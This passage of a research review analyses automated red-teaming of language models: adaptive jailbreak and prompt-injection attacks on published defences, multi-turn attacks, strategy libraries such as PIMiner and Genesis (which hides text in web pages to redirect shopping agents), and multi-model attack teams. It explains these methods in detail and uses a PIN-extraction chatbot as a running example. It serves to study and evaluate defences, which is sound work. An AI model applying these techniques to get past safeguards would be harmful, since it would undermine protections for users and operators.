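Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests. The researchers attacked each defence with the adaptive method that seemed most likely to work, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Their methods were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposed mutations of earlier attacks, and a competition with more than 500 people.

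Two of the defences try to keep the target focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

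A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defence will hold. But these figures don't measure what adaptation adds at an equal budget. Nasr and colleagues didn't limit the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken at all. They also use "adaptive" in a broad sense that includes choosing an attack to suit the defence.

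A fixed set of attacks is also an easier test for a defence than the same number of new, independent attacks, because developers can tune the defence to attacks they already know. For defences that work by changing the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without the defence. New but ordinary attacks might have broken some of these defences too.

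### What changes when budgets and judges are fixed

Zhang and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that an attack's success rate depends partly on how much it searches. They compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours. In the original settings, each attack followed the paper that introduced it, with up to 50 calls to the target. In the limited settings, every attack had at most ten calls and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The researchers also recounted the successes under a stricter rule that required all three judges to agree. The table gives the share of behaviours for which each attack succeeded against GPT-5.

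| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Three judges | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's score came from a lenient judge, while ActorBreaker and X-Teaming relied heavily on restarts. Crescendo's score did not fall when its budget shrank. The rankings changed similarly on the other targets, where Crescendo rose from fourth place to first. Each cell below gives the original result, then the result after both changes.

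| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 44.7% | 97.5% → 40.3% | 83.7% → 34.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 17.6% | 92.5% → 28.9% | 93.1% → 22.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 59.8% | 89.9% → 59.1% | 76.6% → 39.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 19.5% | 59.8% → 17.6% | 52.2% → 18.9% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 67.3% | 72.3% → 63.5% | 61.0% → 45.9% |

Adaptation may still help. After both changes, Crescendo and X-Teaming took the top two places on all four targets, and only these two of the five attacks write each message after reading the previous reply. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of the other attacks, success fell considerably, but changing its rules for revising messages and for retrying or restarting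 made less difference. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

Independent retries did well when each try was a whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with the same general strategy, relying on randomness to make the conversations differ. They gave X-Teaming's message writer a new strategy for each run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same rate, despite the new strategies. Neither attacker learned from its earlier runs, so the test doesn't show whether remembering earlier conversations would have helped.

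In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, independent tries beat revision. One of their attacks makes the target rephrase a request that it has refused. Another, DeepInception, always uses the same science-fiction template. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rephrasing first succeeded on 64% of goals and DeepInception on 32%, but rephrasing could use up to 25 replies per goal while DeepInception had one. The researchers then gave DeepInception five independent replies and rephrasing one chain of five revisions. Rephrasing now trailed by 50 percentage points. This change also reduced the number of separate rephrasing chains, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies.

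Their main results also favor independent tries. An attack that wrote five persuasive versions of each request, without seeing any reply, achieved 52.7% of goals on average across three targets. PAIR, which revises its prompts and could use up to nine replies, achieved 20.7%. But a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the persuasive versions, while PAIR used Vicuna-13B and the rephrasing attack used whichever model it was attacking. A weak model probably can't work out from a refusal what to change. If so, repeating a good idea is a better use of the allowed attempts than revising a poor one.

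### Replaying an attack and discovering it

Another reason for scepticism is that many successful multi-turn attacks are longer than they need to be. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful attacks and deleted messages from the start of each conversation. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that still gets about the original score. Dividing it by the original number of messages gives a ratio, which is 1 if the attack needed every message.

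For the 111 successful X-Teaming attacks that had taken five turns, the average ratio was 0.512, or about two and a half messages out of five. For two-turn attacks, the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so the average of 0.73 means just over half of them worked with the last message alone. TROJail, whose attacker learns through training, showed a similar pattern.

The average of 0.512 probably makes the early messages look less useful than they were, because the method looks for the shortest replay that works, and a short replay can work by luck. Suppose a five-message attack always works in full, and each message removed from the start lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. Every message matters, but if the researchers replay each length once, the shortest successful replay will average 2.5 messages, a ratio of 0.50. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeating the replays would give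 more robust estimates.

They also stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. With the staff chatbot that guards a PIN, an attacker's first two questions might reveal that it treats requests from the IT department differently, and the attacker could then use this in a third message that obtains the PIN. On replay, the third message works alone because it already contains what the attacker learned, but without the first two questions the attacker would probably never have written it.

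Let q be the chance that the attacker writes the winning message, and p the chance that the target complies with it. A try succeeds with probability q × p. Replaying the winning message measures p, but learning from earlier attempts raises q. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 1 in 1,000 for an attacker that has seen nothing. Three independent tries then succeed about 0.15% of the time. If the attacker instead uses two calls for exploratory questions that raise q to 1 in 5, the third message succeeds 10% of the time. In both cases, replaying the winning message would succeed 50% of the time.

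Wei and colleagues' replays show that keeping the whole conversation can make an attack less effective. They ran X-Teaming for five turns on six targets, then gave every failed attack five more. Continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Returning to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5 points, or by 17.4 if the attack kept only the messages needed to recover that turn's score. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than most of the targets in this research, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%, respectively. The third method makes extra calls to find the shorter history, so this comparison also doesn't use an equal number of calls.

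### Which failures adaptation adds

The evidence that adaptation helps is strongest for failures specific to one target. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks that had beaten one of the other two models worked on Opus in only 4 of 150 trials and on GPT-5.4 in 11 of 150. A tester using only attacks borrowed from other models would have found few of either model's failures. An attacker that reads the target's replies can learn what works on that target. In one series, Gemini was deciding whether to accept a conference paper, and the attack succeeded only in round 12, when forged review scores led Gemini to accept a paper it should have rejected. Overall, adaptation had less to add against Gemini, since borrowed attacks worked on it in 29 of 72 trials.

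Adaptation also adds some failures that depend on a conversation, though attackers can find many of these with a plan written in advance. With budgets and judges fixed, Chain of Attack still succeeded on 44.7% of behaviours against GPT-4o, compared with 67.3% for the more adaptive Crescendo. Filters that check one message at a time may miss such failures. One that Talokar and colleagues placed in front of Qwen3-Next lowered STING's score in English by only 3.8%. But a failure found through conversation doesn't always depend on it. Many of the two-turn attacks that Wei and colleagues replayed worked with a single message, so the conversation had helped the attacker find a failure that was already there.

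How much adaptation helps find very rare failures depends on why they are rare. Some messages succeed only once in hundreds of samples, so an attacker that drops a message after one refusal will miss them, while plain repetition may find them. Other failures are rare because very few messages trigger them. Adaptation can help find these if the target's replies change as the attacker gets closer, but if the target answers every unsuccessful message with the same refusal, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from. A tester usually can't tell in advance which kind of failure a target has, which is a reason to spend part of the budget resending promising messages unchanged.

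## Storing past attacks and reusing what worked

An attacker that got the PIN by posing as IT staff might next go after the chatbot's list of staff salaries. The same approach could work straight away, but the attacker would have to rediscover it unless it had been saved in a strategy library. The library's benefit depends on how similar the goals are and how many calls it took to build.

### From an attempt to a stored entry

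Strategy libraries differ in detail, but most of them follow roughly this cycle.

1. Log the attempt. The system saves the goal, the attacker's messages, the target's replies and the judge's verdict.
2. Summarise it. A language model reads the log and writes down why the attempt worked or failed, for example "the chatbot relaxes its rules for IT staff".
3. Store the summary with a score. The system also stores an embedding of the goal, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
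4. Retrieve entries for a new goal. The system computes the new goal's embedding and looks for the closest ones in the library.
5. Adapt an entry. The attacker reads what it has retrieved and writes an attack to suit the new case.
6. Update the record. The system adds the new result, changes a score or corrects the description of when the approach works.

Step 2 is a guess, often based on a single attempt. If that attempt succeeded by luck, the library then stores an explanation for a chance result.

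### A retrieval rule and three entries

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, describe an attacker for agents that write and run code. It gives every stored entry m a score for its relevance to the new case q:

S(m) = cos(qₛ, mₛ) + cos(q_d, m_d) − ρL(m)

Here qₛ and mₛ are embeddings of the general type of risk, such as deleting a protected file, and q_d and m_d are embeddings of the specific case. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. L(m) is the number of steps in the stored attack, counting tool calls and queries to the target, and ρ is a penalty per step. The attacker receives the K entries with the highest scores. Guo and colleagues normally used ρ = 0.02 and K = 3.

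Suppose the new case is the chatbot's PIN, the library has three entries, and K is 2.

| Stored entry | Similarity of type | Similarity of case | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a door code | 0.90 | 0.80 | 12 | 1.46 |
| B: a Wi-Fi password | 0.85 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.54 |
| C: an insulting reply | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.68 |

The attacker gets B first, then A. Without the penalty, A would come first, scoring 1.70 to B's 1.60. With ρ = 1, the scores would be −10.30 for A, −1.40 for B and −0.30 for C, so C would rank first because it is the shortest, even though it is the least relevant.

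Guo and colleagues tried all three values of ρ on 810 test cases. The attacker succeeded in 70.12% of cases with ρ = 0, 72.47% with ρ = 0.02 and 73.70% with ρ = 1. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Surprisingly, a rule that nearly ignores similarity did no worse, probably because the attacker in these tests could retrieve only entries for the same type of risk, which were all already relevant.

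### What the systems store

AutoDAN-Turbo (Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the early system that later researchers usually compare theirs against. It finds jailbreak strategies through its own exploration, adds them to a library, and retrieves them based on the target's replies. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 76% of goals on GPT-4o with only six model calls per goal, after some 60,000 calls to build the library. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it achieved 2% of goals with 258 calls per goal.

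In *PLAGUE*, Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar (2026) found that AutoDAN-Turbo retrieved very little in their runs. They suspect that replies to similar goals don't resemble each other much, so their system compares goals instead. They also observed that only the strategies people had written into AutoDAN-Turbo's library at the start seemed to improve its results noticeably. But they ran only two passes of learning, which may have left it with too little to retrieve.

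AutoRedTeamer stores data on whole attack methods, such as PAIR. For each method, it records the success rate, the number of queries needed and how often the method has been used. It also records which sequences of methods have worked and which methods it chose for earlier test cases. A language model uses these records to pick the next method, so the system learns more about which method to use than about how to word an attack. It started with four methods designed by people, and a second agent added eight more from research papers. This is a more limited version of giving coding agents a library of attack algorithms to redesign.

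On Llama 3.1 70B, AutoRedTeamer achieved 82% of 240 goals and AutoDAN-Turbo 67%, but on GPT-4o AutoDAN-Turbo led 76% to 69%. Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoRedTeamer on Llama with only the human-designed methods, where it achieved 75%, and with only the added methods, where it achieved 78%. The higher rate with both sets shows the value of having more methods to choose from, but not how much the stored success rates help with the choice.

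RedCodeAgent stores only successful cases in its memory. Each entry contains the task, every tool call with the reason for it and the time it took, the target's replies, the final result and the attacker's reflections. The attacker can query the target directly or first call one of five tools, such as one that suggests different code with the same effect. For most tests, the judge is a script that checks what happened in an isolated environment, for example whether a file is gone.

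*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that browse the web for a user. The attacker hides text in a page's code to change one detail of what the agent does, such as which product it buys. It keeps a library of strategies, each stored as either a description or a short program that produces the hidden text, along with the task and a score from 1 to 10. For a new task, the attacker retrieves the ten entries with the most similar tasks. A language model then creates new strategies by randomly changing those that scored below 5 and combining the strengths of those that scored above 5, a procedure known as a genetic algorithm. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 48.8% of tasks when the library held only descriptions, 32.4% when it held only programs, and 53.0% when it held both.

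*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a generator of prompt injections whose library of strategies grows as it moves from one target to the next. Each strategy has a file that describes how it works, which targets and tasks it suits, examples of when it succeeded, and when it is known to fail. For each new case, a router model picks the three most promising files. The attacker then has ten tries and can also read notes on its earlier tries at this case and on other cases in the same set.

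When the set is finished, another model, the digester, updates the library. If a success fits a known strategy, the digester adds it as an example and, if needed, widens the description of where the strategy works. If it doesn't fit, the digester writes a new file. After repeated failures, the digester narrows a strategy's description, so PIMiner, unlike RedCodeAgent, can learn from a run with no successes. Wang and colleagues trained PIMiner on 20 cases from each of two benchmarks against four targets, using at most 1,600 tries. This produced seven strategies in ten files.

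### Removing the memory, or filling it in advance

Guo and colleagues ran RedCodeAgent with and without its memory against two code agents, OpenCodeInterpreter and one based on ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They used 30 cases for each of 27 types of risk. The table gives the share of these 810 cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Memory | Order of cases | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct |
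|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 61.23% | 68.02% |
| Shared across all types of risk | Random | 70.25% | 77.78% |
| Separate for each type of risk | One type at a time | 72.47% | 75.93% |

Memory added 9.0 percentage points against one target and 9.8 against the other, and chance is unlikely to explain two gaps of that size. Guo and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the order of cases has little effect. That is plausible, since the differences are small and point in opposite directions. But the rows also differ in which memories the attacker could use, and a single random order is little evidence of how much results would vary across other orders.

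The number of retrieved entries also made little difference. A version with seven tools, tested on OpenCodeInterpreter, succeeded in 68.77% of cases with one entry, 69.64% with three and 70.49% with five. The average attack shortened from 3.81 steps to 3.57. Guo and colleagues interpret these changes as a benefit of more examples. But in a separate test of the number of tools, the seven-tool version succeeded in 71.83% of cases, apparently also with three entries. Unexplained variation between runs therefore seems to be at least as large as the effect of adding entries.

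They also filled the memory in advance with 36 selected successes, up to three for each type of risk. The success rate was 70.86%, slightly below the 72.47% for an attacker that started with an empty memory. Memory can still be useful despite this result, because an attacker that faces 30 similar cases in a row soon has successes of its own, and the preloaded entries can help only with the first few cases.

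A simpler alternative did nearly as well as RedCodeAgent. Guo and colleagues took each case's original request and the versions produced by four published jailbreak methods, and counted a success if any of the five worked. On OpenCodeInterpreter, this approach succeeded in 68.64% of cases, more than RedCodeAgent did without memory. With memory, RedCodeAgent succeeded in 72.47% and was faster, averaging 121 seconds per case instead of 150. It succeeded in 82 cases where all four published methods had failed, but the totals imply that it also failed in at least 50 where at least one of the five had worked. Much of the benefit of memory may therefore come from getting a weak attacker, here GPT-4o-mini, to use its tools sensibly.

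Preloading helped Genesis much more. Zhang and colleagues tested it against SeeAct, a web agent, allowing ten attempts at each of 600 test tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker and the target used the same model.

| Model | No library | Library empty at the start | Library built on 240 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
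| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

With GPT-5, preloading raised the rate from 19.3% to 24.0%, but the preloaded attacker had also used extra attempts in training. If it made ten attempts at each of the 240 training tasks, it used 2,400 extra attempts, or four for every test task. A fair comparison would give an attacker that starts with an empty library 14 attempts per test task instead of ten. The extra attempts matter less if the tester can reuse the library on later targets.

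In another test, the researchers removed the scores from the library, which also switched off the genetic algorithm. Genesis then succeeded on only 35.1% of tasks with GPT-4o, not much better than with no library. When they stored the target's full response instead of the scores, the success rate recovered to 50.8%, even though the genetic algorithm was still off. The attacker apparently needs to know how an old attempt turned out, but it can learn this from the response instead of a score.

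Retrieval can help much more against one target than another. Bhuiya and colleagues added it to a multi-turn attacker that already planned its conversations and reflected on failures. With a limit of six calls to the target, the share of goals reached rose from 58.2% to 66.2% on OpenAI's o3, but only from 31.0% to 31.8% on Claude Opus 4.1.

### PIMiner against search and trained attackers

Building a library of text is an alternative to training the attacker's weights. Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with PAIR and TAP, which start from scratch on every case, and with RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives each attacker's success rate on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of prompt injection against agents that use tools.

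| Benchmark | Attacker | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | PAIR | 24% | 32% | 1% |
| InjecAgent | TAP | 40% | 54% | 8% |
| InjecAgent | RL-Hammer | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| InjecAgent | PISmith | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecAgent | PIMiner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentDojo | PISmith | 78% | 81% | 38% |
| AgentDojo | PIMiner | 73% | 63% | 53% |

PIMiner's lead over PAIR and TAP is very large, but the figures for the other attackers come from the earlier PISmith paper. PIMiner also generated its attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than people normally used for PAIR and TAP, which could explain part of the difference. InjecAgent is too easy to separate PIMiner from the best trained attackers. On AgentDojo, PIMiner beat PISmith only on GPT-5-nano, one of the four targets it had used to build its library. That comparison had only 30 test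 cases for PIMiner, so its 53% success rate means 16 successes.

PISmith has to train a new attacker for every target, which can take tens of thousands of queries. Wang and colleagues estimate that calls to PIMiner's training targets cost about $20, assuming the tester already has a subscription that covers the models writing the attacks.

The PIMiner paper's own test of the memory is better evidence that the library helps, because it keeps the attacking model and the number of tries fixed. The test used 21 cases from IPIArena, another prompt-injection benchmark, and four targets that PIMiner had not trained on. The baseline was a PAIR-style attacker that remembered only its tries at the current case. Adding both the library and the notes on other cases raised the average success rate by 19.8 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each kind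 of memory also helped on its own, but less than the two combined.

The library also helped models that had not written it. When Wang and colleagues gave it to PAIR with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini rose from 3 cases (14%) to 11 (52%). They left Claude Opus 4.5 out of the memory test because attacks on it so rarely succeeded. The full PIMiner system, with Opus 4.7 writing the attacks, succeeded against Opus 4.5 in one of 21 cases on IPIArena and one of 30 on AgentDojo, which suggests that a library of approaches that worked elsewhere helps little against a model that resists nearly all of them.

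### Stale entries and early favourites

An approach's recorded success rate can stay high after an update to the target stops it from working. Suppose an approach succeeds in 40 of 50 tries before the update and fails every time afterward. After ten failures, its recorded success rate is still 67% (40 of 60), and it takes 30 failures for the rate to fall to 50%. AutoRedTeamer keeps running success rates, so it could be slow to adjust to such a change. RedCodeAgent has a worse problem because it stores only successes and doesn't change an entry's record when the entry is retrieved and fails to help. Keeping separate results for each version of the target, or giving recent tries more weight, would reduce these problems.

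The closest evidence on whether a stored library goes stale comes from moving libraries between models. In Genesis, GPT-5 succeeded on 24.0% of tasks with a library it had built itself, 21.5% with GPT-4o's library, 20.8% with Gemini's and 19.3% when it started with an empty one. The borrowed libraries kept about a third to a half of the benefit. On GPT-4o, borrowed libraries did slightly better than its own, at 54.7% and 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the strategies highly transferable, which fits the GPT-4o results but overstates the GPT-5 ones. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks with their exact wording, the attacks rarely worked on a second model. Strategies probably transfer better because the attacker can adapt them to the new target.

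Early successes can also keep an attacker from exploring. Suppose approach A works 30% of the time and approach B works 60% of the time. The attacker tries each once, and by chance A succeeds and B fails. If the attacker then always picks the approach with the higher recorded success rate, it will never try B again, because B's rate is zero and A's will stay above zero. Nothing appears to be wrong, because the attacker still finds failures in the model using A.

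PIMiner's library has the imbalance that such a process would produce. Two of its seven strategies account for 79 of the stored examples, about 80% of the total. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that those two work best, and that may be right. But the router reads the stored examples when it chooses a strategy, and its instructions favour an existing strategy over starting fresh whenever one plausibly fits, so a strategy with many examples has more chances to gain another. Telling the two explanations apart would require a run in which the attacker sometimes ignored the library. Less common strategies can also matter. All eight examples of one came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a library built only on weaker targets might never have included it.

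Most of these systems leave some room for exploration. AutoRedTeamer deliberately tries methods it has rarely used, PIMiner's router can start from scratch, and PLAGUE retrieves a random strategy if it finds fewer than two that match. In Genesis, turning off random changes to weak strategies lowered the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 53.0% to 49.0%. Exploration could help even more with finding different kinds of failure, but measuring that requires a way to recognise repeated attacks.

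### Test cases that affect one another

If the library grows during a test, each result depends on the cases before it. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 30% of the first 100 cases, while its library is nearly empty, and on 50% of all later cases. Against the same target, this attacker would have a success rate of 30% in a 100-case test and 46.7% in a 600-case test. Genesis and RedCodeAgent both add to their libraries as they work through the test cases, so their scores average the results of an attacker that changed during the test.

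This also distorts comparisons between targets. If a tester attacks an old model and then its replacement with the same growing library, the replacement faces a more experienced attacker and may look less safe than it is. The usual margins of error don't apply either, because they assume that the cases are independent. In RedCodeAgent's tests, one lucky find in the first of 30 similar cases could lead to success in many of the other 29, and all of those successes would count towards the success rate even though the attacker had found only one weakness.

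A tester can avoid most of this by freezing the library before the test and giving every target the same copy. Wang and colleagues froze PIMiner's strategy files, but their attacker still carried notes from one test case to the next. The attacker worked on five cases at a time by default and started a new one whenever another finished, so the notes available for a case could depend on which earlier cases finished first. Clearing the notes between cases would make the results independent but weaken the attacker. A tester who wants the strongest attacker can let it keep learning, but should then repeat the whole test from the same starting library with the cases in several random orders. The spread between those runs shows how much the score depends on the order.

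## Dividing the attack among several models

A strategy library lets one attacker learn from earlier attempts. Researchers have also tried to strengthen attacks by dividing the work among several models. In a team with roles, one model plans how to get the PIN, another writes the messages and a third checks the replies, all within the same attempt. In a parallel search, several complete attackers try to get the PIN at the same time and may share what they find. A coordinator leaves the attacking to existing tools and decides which one to run and what to do with its results.

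All these arrangements need extra model calls, so a team may beat a single attacker only because it does more work.

### Four roles on one goal

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team with a planner, an attacker, a verifier (the judge) and a prompt optimiser. GPT-4o served as planner and verifier, and Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, served as attacker and prompt optimiser. If the goal were the PIN, the team would work as follows.

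1. The planner reads the goal and the verifier's scoring rules and writes ten plans. Each plan has a persona, a setting, an approach and a topic for every turn. The planner then writes four more sets of ten, reading earlier plans so that it doesn't repeat them. The system picks ten of the 50 plans at random.
2. The attacker takes one plan, say one in which an auditor asks about security policy. It reads the current step, the conversation so far and the scores, and writes the next message.
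3. The verifier reads the chatbot's reply and passes on a score from 1 to 5 with a reason. A score of 5 ends the attack.
4. If the score is at least as high as at the previous step, the attacker moves to the next step. If the score has dropped, the optimiser reads the message, the score and the reason, and rewrites the message. It has up to four tries per step, and each one uses up a turn. Only the best version goes into the history that the attacker works from.
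5. If the plan runs out before the limit of seven turns, the planner reads the conversation and adds steps, but it may not change the earlier ones.

Each plan starts with an empty history. If the first plan fails because the chatbot refuses requests from auditors, the published algorithm does not pass this information to the second plan. The team adapts within a conversation, but its ten conversations are therefore nearly independent.

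### What the team achieved, and which parts helped

Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on HarmBench. The table gives the share of goals reached and the average number of plans a successful attack needed.

| Target | Goals reached | Plans per success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 2.7 |
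| Llama 3 70B | 84.9% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 11.0 |

X-Teaming could make up to 500 calls to the target per goal against the two Claude models (50 plans of up to ten turns each), compared with 70 against the others. If every failed plan used all its turns, an average success took about 100 calls on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and six or seven on DeepSeek V3. Even with the larger budget, X-Teaming barely beat ActorAttack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.9% to 66.5%), and it was slightly behind on Llama 3 70B. Its lead was much larger on Gemini 2.0 Flash (87.4% to 42.1%). ActorAttack is called ActorBreaker in the tests with fixed budgets.

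All these targets date from early 2025 or before. Newer models resist the same team better, as Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-5 and Wei and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Luna. Wei and colleagues' replays also suggest that many of the team's successful conversations were longer than necessary.

Rahman and colleagues also claim that their attacks are more varied. They turned ten plans per goal into embeddings and measured how far apart each pair was, on a scale where 0 means the same direction. The average was 0.702 for X-Teaming and 0.278 for ActorAttack. For the messages in successful attacks, the averages were 0.466 and 0.288. These figures show that the texts differ in meaning, but not that they expose different weaknesses. A plan to pose as an auditor differs greatly from a plan to pose as a new employee, yet both may work because the chatbot complies with anyone who claims to be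 staff.

To see which parts mattered, the researchers changed one setting at a time while attacking a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks. With ten plans, seven turns and no optimiser, the attack achieved 70.7% of its goals. Using 40 plans raised this to 97.6%. Keeping ten plans and allowing the optimiser one try per step gave 92.7%, and two tries gave 97.6%. The optimiser's tries count as turns, so adding them did not raise the limit on calls to the target.

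This is the paper's best evidence that one of the roles helps, but it shows only that rewriting a message after a bad reply helps, which a single attacker can also do. The optimiser was the same model as the attacker, with different instructions. The paper reports no test without the planner, or with one model playing all the roles in one conversation.

The test was also small and noisy. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 goals, so each goal changes the result by 2.4 points. Two reports of the same settings, with four optimiser tries, give success rates of 90.2% and 95.1%. Without the optimiser, increasing the number of turns from seven to eight appears to raise success from 70.7% to 92.7%, but success falls to 87.8% at ten turns. One extra turn is unlikely to add 22 points, so part of that increase is probably variation between runs.

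### A team that works in phases

X-Teaming's planner writes a new plan for every attempt. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) instead takes its attacker through five phases in a fixed order: learning what the target does, finding where it refuses, pointing out inconsistencies in those refusals, presenting the request as legitimate work and asking for the full result. Each phase has its own aim, checklist and turn budget.

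After each reply, an analyser rates how firmly the target refused, how cooperative it was and how much it disclosed. Ordinary code uses these ratings and the checklist to choose the next phase. It moves on when the target has met most of the checklist or seems ready, or when the current phase runs out of turns. If the target has already disclosed something useful, it jumps to the last phase. The code also picks one of 31 stored techniques for the next message, favouring those that have worked well and those it has rarely tried.

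Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the messages and, in separate calls, analyses the replies. Three models from other families form a jury. One grades the reply, another challenges that grade, and the third defends the reply. After two rounds of debate, the jury decides each checklist item by majority.

Shen and colleagues tried seven attack goals on each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across three runs, 97.6% to 100% of the 42 attacks succeeded under a lenient rule that required one important item on the final checklist, and 66.7% to 78.6% succeeded under a strict rule that required all the important items. They also stopped the attacker after earlier phases. The planned turns in the table are the sums of the phase budgets.

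| Last phase allowed | Planned turns | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding refusals | 4 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies | 7 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Presenting the request as legitimate work | 9 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| Asking for the full result | 12 | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the success to the depth of the phases. The big jump comes with only two extra turns, so the number of turns alone probably doesn't explain it. But the early phases aren't designed to get the forbidden result, so an attacker that stops there has hardly asked for it. A test of the phases would compare AMT-X with an attacker that has the same 12 turns and the same techniques but can use the techniques in any order. The researchers did not run this test or rerun any earlier attack, and they don't claim that AMT-X succeeds more often than its predecessors.

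### Several attackers at once

PAIR runs a simple parallel search with 30 chains that share no information. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares more elaborate versions, although its agents attack computer networks rather than AI models.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a lead agent works alone, starts other agents that can't see each other's work, or starts a team that shares a communication channel. The lead agent decides how many agents to start. The researchers chose the team setup for their later experiments because it could coordinate across different parts of a network. A chatbot has no such parts, so the result may not apply to attacks on chatbots.

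Parallel searches waste effort mainly by duplicating work. Suppose there are ten ways to approach the PIN chatbot, only one works, and the budget is eight calls.

| Arrangement | Chance of finding it | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker that remembers what it has tried | 80% | 8 |
| Four attackers that divide the approaches between them | 80% | 2 |
| Four attackers that each pick two at random | 59% | 2 |
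| Four attackers that all pick the same two | 20% | 2 |

In this example, sharing saves time but finds nothing that a single attacker with a good record of its attempts would miss. The single attacker may even do better in practice, because it has seven earlier outcomes to draw on for its last call, while the parallel attackers have at most four. Repetition is less wasteful when an approach works only some of the time.

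### A coordinator for existing attacks

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) turns Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming into services that a coordinating model can call. Each service proposes messages and scores replies. The coordinator decides whether to keep an exchange, delete it from the history the target sees, or start another branch.

Dou and Yang tested the coordinator on 200 HarmBench goals with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, as the target. X-Teaming achieved 65.0% of the goals in its original form and 76.0% under the coordinator. The coordinated version succeeded on 47 goals that the original missed and failed on 25 that the original achieved. They report a p-value below 0.001, but a standard test on these paired counts gives about 0.01, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement.

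In 36 of the 47 cases, the coordinator deleted at least one exchange before succeeding. Dou and Yang explain that the original X-Teaming keeps its best message for internal use, while the target has already seen the failed ones. The improvement may therefore come mostly from backtracking, which Crescendo already does with a single attacker. With Crescendo as the service, the coordinator reached 91.0% of goals and Microsoft's PyRIT version reached 87.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

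Each test used one attack at a time, so none measured whether the coordinator can choose well among several. AutoRedTeamer does choose among attacks, but its tests also did not isolate how much this helps.

### Reorganising the team during a case

A fixed team may suit one goal and waste effort on another. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a controller, based on the open model Mixtral 8x22B, to reorganise the team while it works on a goal. They call the system L2C.

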